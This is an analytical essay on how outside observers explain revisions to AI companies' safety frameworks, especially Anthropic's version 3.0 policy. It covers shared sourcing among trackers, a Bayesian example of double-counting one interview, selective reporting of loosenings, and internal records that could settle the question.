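The observers share sources and people, so their agreement on a cause is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that view separately. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, though its own panel does the scoring. It also uses AI Lab Watch's data, but only to track technical research in its existential safety section, so this overlap doesn't affect its finding about weaker pause pledges. One of the institute's reviewers, Robert Trager, directs the Oxford Martin initiative and holds a post at GovAI.

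The shared testimony matters more for questions of cause. Gallagher and GovAI both draw on Karnofsky's long post. Gallagher also relies on what Kaplan told TIME, which PC Gamer repeated, and Painter also spoke to TIME. Much of the published explanation of version 3.0 therefore comes from two people at Anthropic, Karnofsky and Kaplan.

Repetition can make a claim look much better supported than it is. The tests described above draw informally on Bayesian logic, as Andrew Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014). In Bayesian reasoning, one multiplies the initial odds of one explanation over another by how much more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second.

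Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that competition was the main cause of a revision, so the odds are 1 to 1. An executive then gives an interview blaming competitors. If such an interview is twice as likely when competition was the main cause as when it wasn't, the odds become 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

Three trackers now publish articles quoting the interview. A reader who treats each article as new evidence doubles the odds three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, and becomes 89% confident. But there was only one interview, so the correct figure is still 67%.

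Real trackers do more than repeat each other. Suppose two of the three also did some checking of their own, and that this made each one's agreement 1.2 times as likely if competition was the main cause than if it was not. The odds would be 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.88 to 1, or about 74%. That is higher than one interview justifies but well below 89%.

The answer also depends on how readily executives blame their rivals. Suppose they would do so almost regardless of the true cause, so that the interview is only 1.2 times as likely if competition was the cause as if it wasn't. The interview would then raise a reader's estimate that competition was the cause from 50% to only about 55%.

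### What observers notice

Changes that tighten a safety policy get less attention than changes that loosen it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards, but Gallagher's article doesn't mention it. Even GovAI's careful analysis of version 3.0 needed an update on 17 March 2026 to add information about Anthropic's promise to match rivals' better safeguards.

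Observers sometimes disagree about what is new. The Future of Life Institute describes the yearly outside review of Anthropic's compliance as a positive change, while GovAI lists it among the commitments Anthropic maintained. The institute's July 2026 grading sheet also lists xAI's August 2025 framework as current, although xAI had published a newer one in December 2025.

Watching mainly for loosenings is a poor way to find out what causes revisions, though it is reasonable if the aim is to warn the public. Suppose companies loosen ten rules and tighten ten, and trackers report eight of the loosenings and two of the tightenings. Readers would see that 80% of the reported changes were loosenings and would look for a cause that only loosens rules. Competition as Gallagher describes it would fit. They would hardly notice Amodei's race to the top, in which companies copy each other's better practices,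 even if it were just as common.

Differences in disclosure also skew the sample. Four of the nine companies in FLI's index have no published framework, so outsiders can't see whether they have weakened one. Anthropic has made more promises, in more detail, than most developers, so it has more public commitments that it could be seen breaking.

The observers' own aims matter too, since each tends to give an explanation that supports a remedy they already favour. Gallagher wants outside standards and independent verification, and blames competition, which would make them necessary. Karnofsky wants companies to be free to correct bad rules, and finds that the old rules were badly designed. People often favour a remedy because of their diagnosis, so this doesn't make either of them wrong. But statements that go against an author's leanings deserve extra weight, such as Greenblatt's innocent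 explanations for version 2.2 and Williams and Freund's change of mind about version 3.0.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what people inside the companies knew and said before each revision, some of which is probably recorded in writing.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Dated drafts of version 3.0, with comments | When the rewrite began, and whether the clauses about competitors were there from the start |
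| Board minutes and papers sent to the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Which reasons the people approving the change heard, and whether anyone mentioned a launch or the Pentagon |
| Records of capability decisions and security checks | Whether a model was about to cross a threshold whose safeguards the company couldn't provide |
| Internal release schedules from the same months | Whether work on a revision sped up or slowed down with a launch |
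| Correspondence with investors and suppliers of computing power | Whether any backer objected to a possible pause, as Hermle and Leicht's argument predicts |
| Legal advice on SB 53 and the EU's code of practice | Whether lawyers asked for softer wording or a separate document |

The drafts would be the most useful, because they would establish the order of events without relying on Karnofsky's memory. People who write board minutes know that regulators or courts may read them later, so they may tidy up the stated rationale. Comments on an early draft, written only to persuade a colleague, would be better evidence.

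Companies are unlikely to publish most of this, and lawyers would normally keep their advice confidential. Outside reviewers with access to internal data could examine some of it. METR has had such access at Anthropic, but its job was to assess risk. The yearly review that Anthropic commissions checks whether the company followed its procedures, so the reviewers have no reason to ask why the policy changed.

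It would be easier for the Future of Life Institute, whose survey already includes questions about safety frameworks, to ask each company when somebody first proposed a given revision and what reason that person gave. Companies could decline to answer, as four of the nine did with the whole survey in 2026, but a date would reveal little confidential information. If somebody proposed the version 2.2 revision months before the Opus 4 launch, that would be evidence against Greenblatt's suspicion.
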